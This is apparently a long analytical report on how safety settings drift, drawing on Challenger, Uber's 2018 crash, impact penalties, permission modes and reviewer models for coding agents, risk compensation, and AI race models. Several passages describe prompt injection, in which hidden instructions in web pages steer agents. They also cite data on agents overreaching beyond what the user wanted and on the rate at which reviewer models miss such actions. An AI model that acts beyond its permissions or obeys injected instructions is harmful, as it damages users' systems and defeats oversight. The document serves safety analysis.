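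In 1985, after a flight with extensive damage, NASA managers put a launch constraint, a formal status for serious safety problems, on the boosters. The booster project manager then waived it for each remaining flight before *Challenger*, although nobody had fixed the joint.

NASA's four-level review before each launch should have caught the problem. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packs of charts. By the top level, they had cut the risk assessment to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. Outside safety inspectors rarely visited and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the erosion, but the way the organisation passed on information hid how serious it was.

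On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and they feared the O-rings would fail in the cold. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that pressure to launch on schedule had by then reversed the burden of proof. Staff had once needed to establish that a flight was safe before it could go ahead, but now the engineers had to prove it unsafe to stop it. They did not have enough data to persuade the managers, as Columbia Magazine notes. Under the old burden of proof, that lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

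The same reversal can happen with an agent's settings. When a team first deploys a coding agent, someone who wants to turn off approval prompts may have to explain why that is safe. A year later, with the prompts off, someone who wants them back may have to point to an accident.

### Why Vaughan rejects the picture of knowing gamblers

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident described managers who broke rules and ignored their engineers to stay on schedule. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because officials kept flying after they had got away with it last time.

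Vaughan started from a similar assumption, choosing *Challenger* as an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. For example, a waiver at NASA was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and that it justified an exception, but the commission took "waiving" the launch constraint to mean ignoring it.

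Other evidence against the managers also looked different when she read the original documents. The charts for many shuttle parts included the words "acceptable risk" because NASA's procedure required engineers to decide whether the risks left after their precautions were acceptable. The commission reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design unacceptable in 1977. But Ray had written that making *no change* to it was unacceptable, and he later joined the team that made the changes he had listed. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted the erosion.

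Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from a mistake by people who followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe. But she also thinks money and schedules mattered, because they shaped what engineers and managers regarded as a serious problem. A booster manager told her that faulty parachutes took up far more of the working day than eroded O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster in the sea, while the erosion had no serious economic consequences. People who spend the day on whatever costs money now can neglect a greater danger without deciding to accept it.

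Her account is more convincing for the years of erosion than for the night before the launch. Managers and engineers had until then agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk, but that night the engineers objected and were overruled. Even if the managers sincerely thought the launch was safe, they arguably should have treated the objection as new evidence.

*Challenger* also shows that standards can drift even when people analyse the risk before each decision. NASA's engineers analysed it many times, with charts and formal reviews. But they had come to treat earlier successes as part of the standard, so each new analysis was likely to end in approval for the next flight. An operator who reviews an agent's settings every month could let them drift in the same way by asking only whether this month was worse than the last.

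NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after insulating foam struck it. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and staff had come to see this as tolerable. In *System Effects*, Vaughan draws on her work for the *Columbia* investigation to explain why the reforms after *Challenger* had not prevented the loss. NASA had created a new safety office but had not given it the direct authority that the commission wanted, and the office's local branches got their money from the activities they oversaw. Later political and budget decisions undid some of the other reforms.

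NASA still responded to clear threats in these years. When engineers found a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, it stopped flights until they had repaired the duct. The problems it came to tolerate were ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to survive.

### Uber's emergency braking

The closest case to an AI agent's conservatism setting comes from a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under computer control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

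The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, because the system often detected dangers that weren't there and made violent manoeuvres to avoid them. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg. Uber's design did not use maximum braking if it would only reduce the force of a crash, so the car sounded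 a warning and began to slow down gradually.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system. Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, to prevent conflicts between the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

That left the human operator, who was looking at a phone. Uber had used two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it removed one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

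The Uber case closely fits Rasmussen's account of layered defences. Uber had a reason for each change, and false alarms were a real problem, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. But adding the delay and disabling the Volvo system both relied on an attentive operator, and Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed when the operator's attention lapsed. The case fits gradual drift less well, because the NTSB did not describe a delay that grew longer month by month. Uber's engineers may have made one deliberate choice and misjudged the risk.

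### The same argument about AI

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's account to AI. They identify four mechanisms in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four are present in the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

Production pressure leads people to see safety work as an obstacle. AI companies face this pressure from commercial competition and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Past success also creates false assurance. If a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the company takes this as proof that the model and the tests are good, which makes a stricter standard for the next model harder to defend.

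Barkett and colleagues also see structural secrecy at AI companies, where safety researchers and the people who decide on releases work in different teams with different incentives. The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, since AI companies write, run and enforce many of their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

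This analysis concerns developers' safety policies rather than operators' settings for an agent. Some of it applies easily to those settings. A programmer on a deadline is under production pressure, and a month of harmless commands gives false assurance. Structural secrecy requires an organisation large enough for information to stay within separate groups. It could arise in a firm where programmers see what the agent does and a separate team sets its permissions, but not for a programmer working alone.

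Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who makes a more direct argument about agents. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Nobody can rely on a language model to refuse such instructions every time, yet companies increasingly let agents act on this material without a person checking. Because this usually goes well, they relax their precautions further. Rehberger says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

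The problem is worse in his example than in *Challenger* because the weakness is harder to detect. Engineers could see and measure the damage to the O-rings after each flight, but an agent that would obey a hidden instruction looks the same as one that wouldn't until someone tries it. A year without attacks may only mean that no attacker was interested, and attackers have more reason to be interested once many firms have given their agents wide permissions. Willison worries that nobody will care about the weakness until an attack causes serious and well-publicised economic harm.

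OpenAI advises against running Codex with no sandbox and no approvals, so an operator who does this every day is departing from a written standard. This partly answers the objection that nothing is being normalised because there was never a standard to depart from. NASA had written expectations for its joints, while the rules for using agents are only a few years old. Barkett and colleagues reply that the lack of an established standard makes the danger greater, because whatever the industry does becomes the baseline.

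### How far the cases support the view

Nearly all this evidence comes from disasters. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. If 10 firms had a disaster after a period of drift, case studies of those firms would look the same whether 20 firms had drifted in total or 1,000. The disaster rate among firms that drifted would be 50% in the first case and 1% in the second.

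NASA's records offer a hint of the missing comparison. Vaughan found that engineers had accepted anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, and that anomalies occurred on every mission. Two of the accepted anomalies each destroyed a shuttle. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. If the process is that common, much of it presumably never leads to a disaster. This is more reassuring for an operator whose coding agent could at worst lose an afternoon of work than for one whose agent could wipe a hospital's records.

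Hindsight is another problem, because after an accident every departure from the rules looks like a warning, as the waivers did to the commission. The alarm project at Boston Medical Center looks like careful learning partly because it ended well. If a patient had died after a silenced warning, an investigator could have used the same facts to describe tired staff gradually turning off their alarms.

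Measuring drift before an accident would avoid this, but is hard to do in software. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains that many useful signals are shares of a whole, such as the division of a team's effort between different kinds of work. When one share rises, another must fall, and standard monitoring tools can flag a safe trade-off as growing risk. Software also changes so often that a monitoring model may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict.

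Barkett and colleagues propose a more practical test based on when rules change. If a company is learning, its changes should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and its rules should become more permissive over time. They suggest applying the test to AI companies' published safety policies, whose revisions are dated. They have not carried it out, and they accept that the present evidence fits both explanations.

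The same test would work for an agent's settings if operators recorded the date of each change and the reason for it. The test gives a mixed result for Waymo's stated reasons for its bolder driving style. Expansion is a competitive reason, but the company could have learned from experience that passive cars disrupt traffic.

Some organisations have run hazardous operations for decades with very few accidents, which is a further difficulty for the drift view. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the usual examples include air traffic control and aircraft carriers. According to Cook and Rasmussen, their inner safety line stays relatively fixed, they deliberately limit how far their operations can swing, and their staff share an accurate idea of how close they are to that line. *It's time to step it up*, an article on safety investigations in healthcare, lists other explanations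 from this research. Staff have overlapping skills and responsibilities, so one person can notice another's mistake, and the organisation makes room for training, testing and different points of view.

These organisations also face pressure to save money and effort, so drift isn't inevitable. But their protection is expensive, and much of it comes from outside. Cook and Rasmussen note that regulators usually watch such industries closely, as they do commercial aviation and nuclear power in the United States. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop has no regulator, no colleague with overlapping duties and no shared understanding of where the boundary lies. Only the programmer's own caution counters the constant pressure to turn off the prompts.

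## The view that caution should be made cheaper to keep

A programmer who sees three hundred approval prompts a day is much more tempted to turn them off than one who sees three. On this view, operators loosen settings because caution makes extra work for them, so engineers who reduce that work also remove much of the reason to loosen the settings.

People who hold this view can still believe that settings drift. They would weaken the pressure to loosen settings instead of asking operators to resist it. Support for the view comes from theory and simulations for impact penalties, and mostly from companies' own data for coding agents. The main objection comes from road safety.

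### Why a coarse penalty is expensive

The hypothetical chemical plant in Lindner and colleagues' 2021 paper has a coarse penalty, which measures how much an agent changes the world regardless of whether anyone minds. Such a penalty hinders the agent because nearly every action changes something. Even an agent that only moves around can eventually alter the weather, because small disturbances grow. If the penalty doesn't distinguish slightly different weather, which nobody minds, from a hurricane, a penalty weight λ low enough to let the agent move may also be too low to prevent serious harm.

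Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them. Limiting its foresight doesn't solve this, because the agent must foresee harm to avoid it.

Suppose a coding agent has to speed up a slow program. It can do nothing, rewrite the program carefully, or take a shortcut that breaks two files another team depends on.

| Plan | V | Harmless file changes | Harmful file changes |
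|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful rewrite | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 12 | 18 | 2 |

If P counts every changed file, both working plans have an impact of 20, and the shortcut scores 2 more than the careful rewrite at any λ, so the agent never chooses the careful rewrite. It takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.6 and does nothing when λ is above 0.6.

If P counts only harmful changes, the careful rewrite scores 10 at any λ and the shortcut scores 12 − 2λ, so the agent chooses the careful rewrite whenever λ is above 1. Caution then reduces the value the operator gets by 2 units, rather than by all 12 as under the coarse penalty. The operator can also raise λ from 2 to 20 for a wider safety margin without losing any more value.

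It is hard to know which two of the 20 changes are harmful. Lindner and colleagues noted that a designer could give some effects more weight than others, but then someone has to specify what matters in every situation, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. They left this as an open problem. A penalty can even discourage the result that the task was meant to achieve. In an example they discuss, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls. The robot then puts it back, because that brings the world closer to what would have happened without the robot.

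### Better penalties since 2021

Turner and colleagues showed in SafeLife that a better P can make an agent cautious with less loss of performance. Later researchers have also tried to make better use of λ and human advice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes raising λ steadily during training, by default from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent first learns the task and then learns to do it with fewer side effects.

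Agents can also ask people which side effects matter. Lindner and colleagues suggested that a high penalty could prompt an agent to seek advice. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an agent chooses what kind of feedback to request in different situations. In four simulated settings, it learned efficiently from this feedback to reduce side effects. Efficiency matters here because this kind of caution takes up people's attention.

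The method that Overman and Bayati built for language-model agents relies on several "overseers", which can be smaller models or simple checks. They score each action the agent is considering, along with a conservative alternative such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the gaps between these scores. After each action, the method updates λ by the rule

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss from the action, between 0 and 1, α is the target rate of bad outcomes, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 1 and α is 0.05, each harmless action lowers λ by 0.05 and each full violation raises it by 0.95. λ therefore stays level when one action in 20 is a violation.

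Overman and Bayati tested the method on software tasks and in text-based games. On the software tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm. In the games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. Violation rates came close to the chosen targets in both tests.

The method does not fully solve the problem of valuing side effects. Its penalty ignores the direction of each gap, so it penalizes an action that an overseer rates far better than doing nothing as heavily as one the overseer rates far worse. The update rule also needs someone to notice each violation. If harm goes undetected, λ keeps falling, and the rule automatically reproduces drift.

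### Claude Code's permission modes

A more familiar drawback of caution in coding agents is the time people spend answering permission prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, each with a different balance of convenience and oversight.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the working folder | Sensitive work or unfamiliar code |
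| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands | Code the user is reviewing |
| Plan | Read files and run commands that a second model approves | Exploring code before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to a second model's checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Read files and use tools the user approved earlier, with other requests refused | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without checks | Isolated machines only |

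Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, when manual approval was the default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but approval fatigue probably also raised the rate.

Users who wanted fewer prompts had two main alternatives. One was a sandbox, which reduced prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026). But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break its isolation. The other was to turn off all checks, which takes no effort to maintain but offers no protection.

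In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. Anthropic tested this model on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and the model blocked about 40 (0.4%). It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

A stricter reviewer would let fewer dangerous actions through but interrupt more harmless work. The reviewer therefore has a conservatism setting of its own, and the developer has to decide how much interruption users will tolerate.

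OpenAI gave the same reason for having a second model review the agent's actions in Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that the friction of approving actions harms security because frustrated users switch to full access, write overly broad permission rules or approve commands they don't understand. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times, whereas with automatic review the agent stopped to ask them three times. In a separate test on artificial cases, the reviewing model refused 90.3% of overreaching actions.

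Data on Claude Code users support the claim that people loosen settings to avoid prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week, and many rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

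These figures show how common loosening is when a setting is burdensome, but not how much of it stops when the burden falls. The announcement doesn't compare how often people bypassed checks before and after auto mode became available.

### Who gains from automatic review

Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned all checks off. For people who carefully review every action, it calls the change "arguably a regression", because they replace their own judgment with that of a model that sometimes makes mistakes.

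If a careful reviewer catches 95% of overreaching actions, switching to an auto mode that catches 83% raises the share that gets through from 5% to 17%. For a user with no checks, the same switch lowers that share from 100% to 17%. If all users belonged to one of these two groups, auto mode would catch more on average as long as more than about one user in eight had no checks. A new default can therefore improve overall safety while making the most careful users less safe.

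By August, Anthropic had evidence that careful reviewers were rare. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts refused it only about 5% of the time.

This is strong evidence against relying on routine approval, though the exact gap may differ in ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not damage their own projects. A programmer who could lose a month of work might read more closely. The study also provides little evidence about specialists reviewing a few high-stakes changes, for which Anthropic still recommends human review.

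Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own modes, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks rather than in the quality of review.

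A better reviewer could also help the careful users. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs each command in a sandbox, shows a reviewing model what changed, and undoes the changes if that model refuses. On 682 test tasks, agents caused harm in 6.7% of cases with this system and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing ones. On another 102 dangerous tasks, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The new system blocked only 1.0% of 102 matching harmless tasks.

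Wu and colleagues also found that predicting a command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the effects reduced both. For a coding agent, observing the effects is a way to get a better P. A sandbox can restore a deleted file but cannot recall data that has left the machine, so their system cuts off outside network access while a command runs.

### When operators spend the savings

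The main objection is risk compensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking more risk. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre, illustrates it with airbags that reduce the risk of injury in a given crash by 25%. Deaths may fall by less than that if drivers respond by driving faster or more recklessly.

If engineers expect a device to reduce harm by a share E, and users offset a share c of that reduction by taking more risk, the actual reduction is (1 − c)E. Users keep the whole safety benefit at c = 0 and none of it at c = 1, and above 1 they are less safe than before. Users of an AI agent could offset the benefit by giving the agent larger tasks or wider permissions, or by watching it less.

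In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the theory that drivers accept a certain level of risk and respond to extra protection by taking more risks until they return to that level. Munich taxi drivers were randomly assigned cars with or without antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking. The two groups had similar overall crash rates but different types of crash. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

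American evidence points the other way. NHTSA measured car speeds in real traffic and found no sign that drivers with antilock brakes behaved differently. In another study, NHTSA found that they did not drive faster, accelerate faster or press the brake pedal harder than other drivers, contrary to earlier test-track results. Cars with antilock brakes did seem to have more single-vehicle crashes. The agency concluded that changes in driver behaviour could not explain the increase, so a safety device can fall short of its expected benefit even if its users do not take more risks.

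Taxi drivers may have compensated more because they can use the time saved to take another fare, while most private drivers gain little by arriving a minute early. This is only a possible explanation, and *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), another study of taxi drivers, noted that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure lead people to adapt to it. If the explanation is right, it matters for agents because most operators can turn saved time directly into more work.

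*Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, describes how whole organisations can do something similar. Its archetypes are recurring patterns of feedback that make an organisation less safe over time. In one, a safety programme reduces incidents, so people feel safer and the organisation moves investment from safety to performance. The higher performance creates new risks. In another, which closely resembles drift, managers cut oversight because a low accident rate makes it look wasteful.

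One of their cases shows how a backup can weaken other checks. An Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent excess pressure, and a second valve in case the first failed. When the first valve failed to open, its indicator light still came on, because the light showed only that power had reached the valve. The operator thought the valve had opened and did not use the backup, and the system exploded. Engineers had not examined the wiring, partly because the second valve had made them overconfident. A team that adds an automatic reviewer could similarly stop checking whether its sandbox still works.

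Yet the archetypes also support making caution easier to keep. Marais and Leveson describe a plant that responds to poor maintenance by writing more detailed procedures and supervising workers more closely. The workers lose motivation or follow the procedures blindly, and the added restrictions can make the original problem worse. Adding approval prompts after an agent makes a mistake could have the same effect.

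### How much of the benefit remains

Coding-agent users do use some of the time saved by fewer interruptions to take on more work. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four sessions in parallel, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. At businesses that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes for review, although people who already produced more may have been more likely to choose it.

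An increase of that size would not cancel the benefit for someone who previously had no checks. If 17% of overreaching actions get through and the agent does 25% more work, the expected number getting through falls to about 21% of its former level. The user would have to give the agent almost six times as much work to return to the original risk. But for a careful reviewer who used to catch 95% of overreaching actions, the same changes multiply the expected number getting through by 4.25.

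This calculation assumes that each task is as dangerous as before. If the user also gives the agent access to a production database, one missed action can do far more damage. The type of work therefore matters more than the amount, and the examples in Vorwerck are mildly encouraging. The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic selected these customer stories, so they show that people can relax approval selectively, but not how often they do.

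Defenders of making caution less burdensome can also argue that the aim is partly to let operators get more work done. If an operator gets twice as much useful work done at the same total risk, society may be better off even though safety has not improved. This defence fails if the operator keeps the extra value while other people bear the risk, or if nobody measures the remaining risk.

Marais and Leveson recommend that organisations monitor risk continuously, even when accidents are rare, and base oversight on the long-term trend in risk. They also recommend absolute safety goals, preferably tied to an outside standard, so that managers cannot quietly lower them under pressure. Both recommendations fit Rasmussen's advice to make the safety boundary visible. A firm using a coding agent could measure how often its reviewer misses planted dangerous commands, and require the reviewer to meet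 a fixed standard before allowing the agent longer runs or wider access.

The target α in Overman and Bayati's method works in a similar way. λ can fall when the agent behaves well, but α, the acceptable rate of bad outcomes, stays the same. However, the user chooses α, so an operator who wants more output can raise it instead of lowering λ directly.

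## Whether the setting an operator prefers is too loose for others

An operator who can choose an acceptable rate of bad outcomes will choose one that suits the operator. But some of the harm usually falls on other people, such as a cyclist next to a robotaxi or the customers whose records a coding agent deletes. So even without any drift, an operator could estimate the risks correctly and still pick a setting that is too loose for everyone else.

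### One operator choosing alone

A small model made for this report illustrates how the gap arises. Its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real agent's risk.

Let x be the looseness of the setting, from 0 at the strictest to 1 at the loosest. The benefit is 2x − x², so each further step of loosening adds less than the one before. Expected harm is 4x², so each further step adds more harm than the one before. The operator bears a share s of the harm, through damage to its own property, compensation or lost business, and other people bear the rest. The operator's net gain is

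2x − x² − 4sx²

The operator gains from loosening until the extra benefit of a small step, 2 − 2x, equals the extra harm the operator bears, 8sx. The best setting for the operator is therefore x = 1/(1 + 4s).

An operator who bears all the harm chooses a setting of 0.2, which is also the best setting when all harm counts. An operator who bears a quarter of the harm chooses 0.5. Expected harm then rises more than sixfold, from 0.16 to 1, while the benefit only about doubles, from 0.36 to 0.75. Because the harm exceeds the benefit, people as a whole would be better off at the strictest setting, where both are zero. The operator still prefers a setting of 0.5 because its benefit minus its share of the harm is 0.5 there, compared with 0.32 at a setting of 0.2.

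The share s varies widely between agents. A programmer whose agent can damage only the programmer's own files bears nearly all the harm, so there is little conflict with anyone else. A firm whose agent handles other people's medical records may bear much less of the harm, unless courts or customers make it pay.

The model also assumes that the operator keeps the whole benefit. If it keeps only a share b, its best setting becomes b/(b + 4s), which is too loose only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm. An operator with a quarter of each chooses 0.2, the same as the public would. One with half the benefit and all the harm chooses about 0.11, which is too strict. Waymo may be partly in this position, because a robotaxi that holds up less traffic, or crashes less than the human driver it replaces, helps people who don't pay it a fare.

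### Adding a rival

Suppose two operators compete for the same customers, and each bears a quarter of the harm its own agent causes. Each also gains an amount equal to its own looseness minus its rival's, perhaps because the faster coding service takes work from the slower one. One operator's gain is the other's loss, so this competition adds nothing to their combined earnings.

Each operator now does best at 0.75, whatever the other does.

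| Settings | Each operator earns | Expected harm from each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Both at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both at 0.75 | 0.375 | 2.25 |
| One at 0.5, the other at 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.625 | 1 and 2.25 |

Expected harm is about 14 times the level at 0.2. The operators have also made themselves worse off, since each would have earned 0.5 if both had stayed at 0.5. But if only one stays there, the other can move to 0.75 and earn 0.625, leaving the first with 0.25. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies.

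Both operators would gain from a rule that held them to 0.5, and they would prefer any shared limit between 0.25 and 0.75 to competing without one. A limit of 0.2 would leave each with 0.32, less than the 0.375 each earns with no limit. Rivals may therefore sincerely ask for a shared limit and still oppose the one the public would choose.

The move from 0.2 to 0.5 comes from harm to other people, and the move from 0.5 to 0.75 comes from the contest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar division in a much more detailed model of AI companies, and adds the weight firms give to the future. Merging the two operators would be only a partial remedy, because it would end the contest but the merged firm would still prefer 0.5.

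### The race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's precautions matter. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

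A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, even their own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. But the added risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, which happens once in n races if there are n teams. Balancing the two gives a disaster risk of

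1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. A larger n raises the risk because each team is less likely to be the one that has to live with its own shortcuts.

Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2. When μ is 2, the best possible team leads the worst possible team by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
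|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. In this model, having no information is never more dangerous than having some, though the other two rows can switch order when enmity is low.

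More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In the race model, competition makes teams careless. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, because a disaster wipes out everything it values. In the two-operator illustration, an operator would be too loose even without a rival, because other people bear most of the harm. Information about a rival also makes no difference there, since 0.75 is the best choice whatever the rival does.

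A race for a single prize describes developers better than operators, who usually share a market for years. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little, then a little more, as the others do the same. From inside any one team, this would look much like Rasmussen's drift.

Their result that making rivals' capabilities visible could speed up a race depends on each team choosing only once. When firms choose repeatedly, one can slow down on condition that the other does too, but this is difficult if neither can see how far the other has got. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. Making capabilities visible could therefore help two firms keep an agreement to slow down.

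*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a repeated choice of this kind between two firms, which can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Greater danger, faster progress in safety research and more patience all favour restraint. But racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research can advance almost as fast as AI development. The restrained firms pause only while their capabilities are not too far above the safety threshold. Beyond that point they race, so a late slowdown may be harder to sustain.

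### What companies did with costly commitments

The closest public evidence on how rivals affect caution concerns AI companies' safety commitments, which developers write to govern when they train and release models. An operator changing an agent's approval mode is in a different position, but the commitments show how companies treat an expensive precaution that a rival may not match.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The revision of February 2026 narrowed the conditions for delay. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they apply to highly capable models, meaning roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

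- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

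If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. These conditions do not cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which both operators in the illustration choose 0.75. The July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic gave a "collective action problem" as its reason: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that government action had been slow, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards. It kept its existing protections.

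Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy was less firm than many people thought. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic started from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker requirements that it will tighten if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

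Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think openness about a constraint was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also describe an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. A strict rule can therefore distort the measurements it depends on. Their main worry about other companies is that those companies will cite the revision to justify weakening their own promises, without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced with it.

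Anthropic's argument goes further than the illustration. In the illustration, if two operators both use a setting of 0.75 and one changes to 0.2, their combined expected harm falls from 4.5 to about 2.4, even though the other does not change. But the cautious operator's result also falls, from a gain of 0.375 to a loss of 0.23. If that operator then closed and all its customers moved to the rival, the rival's agent would do more work and the harm could return to its old level, so restraint by one company can be useless or worse.

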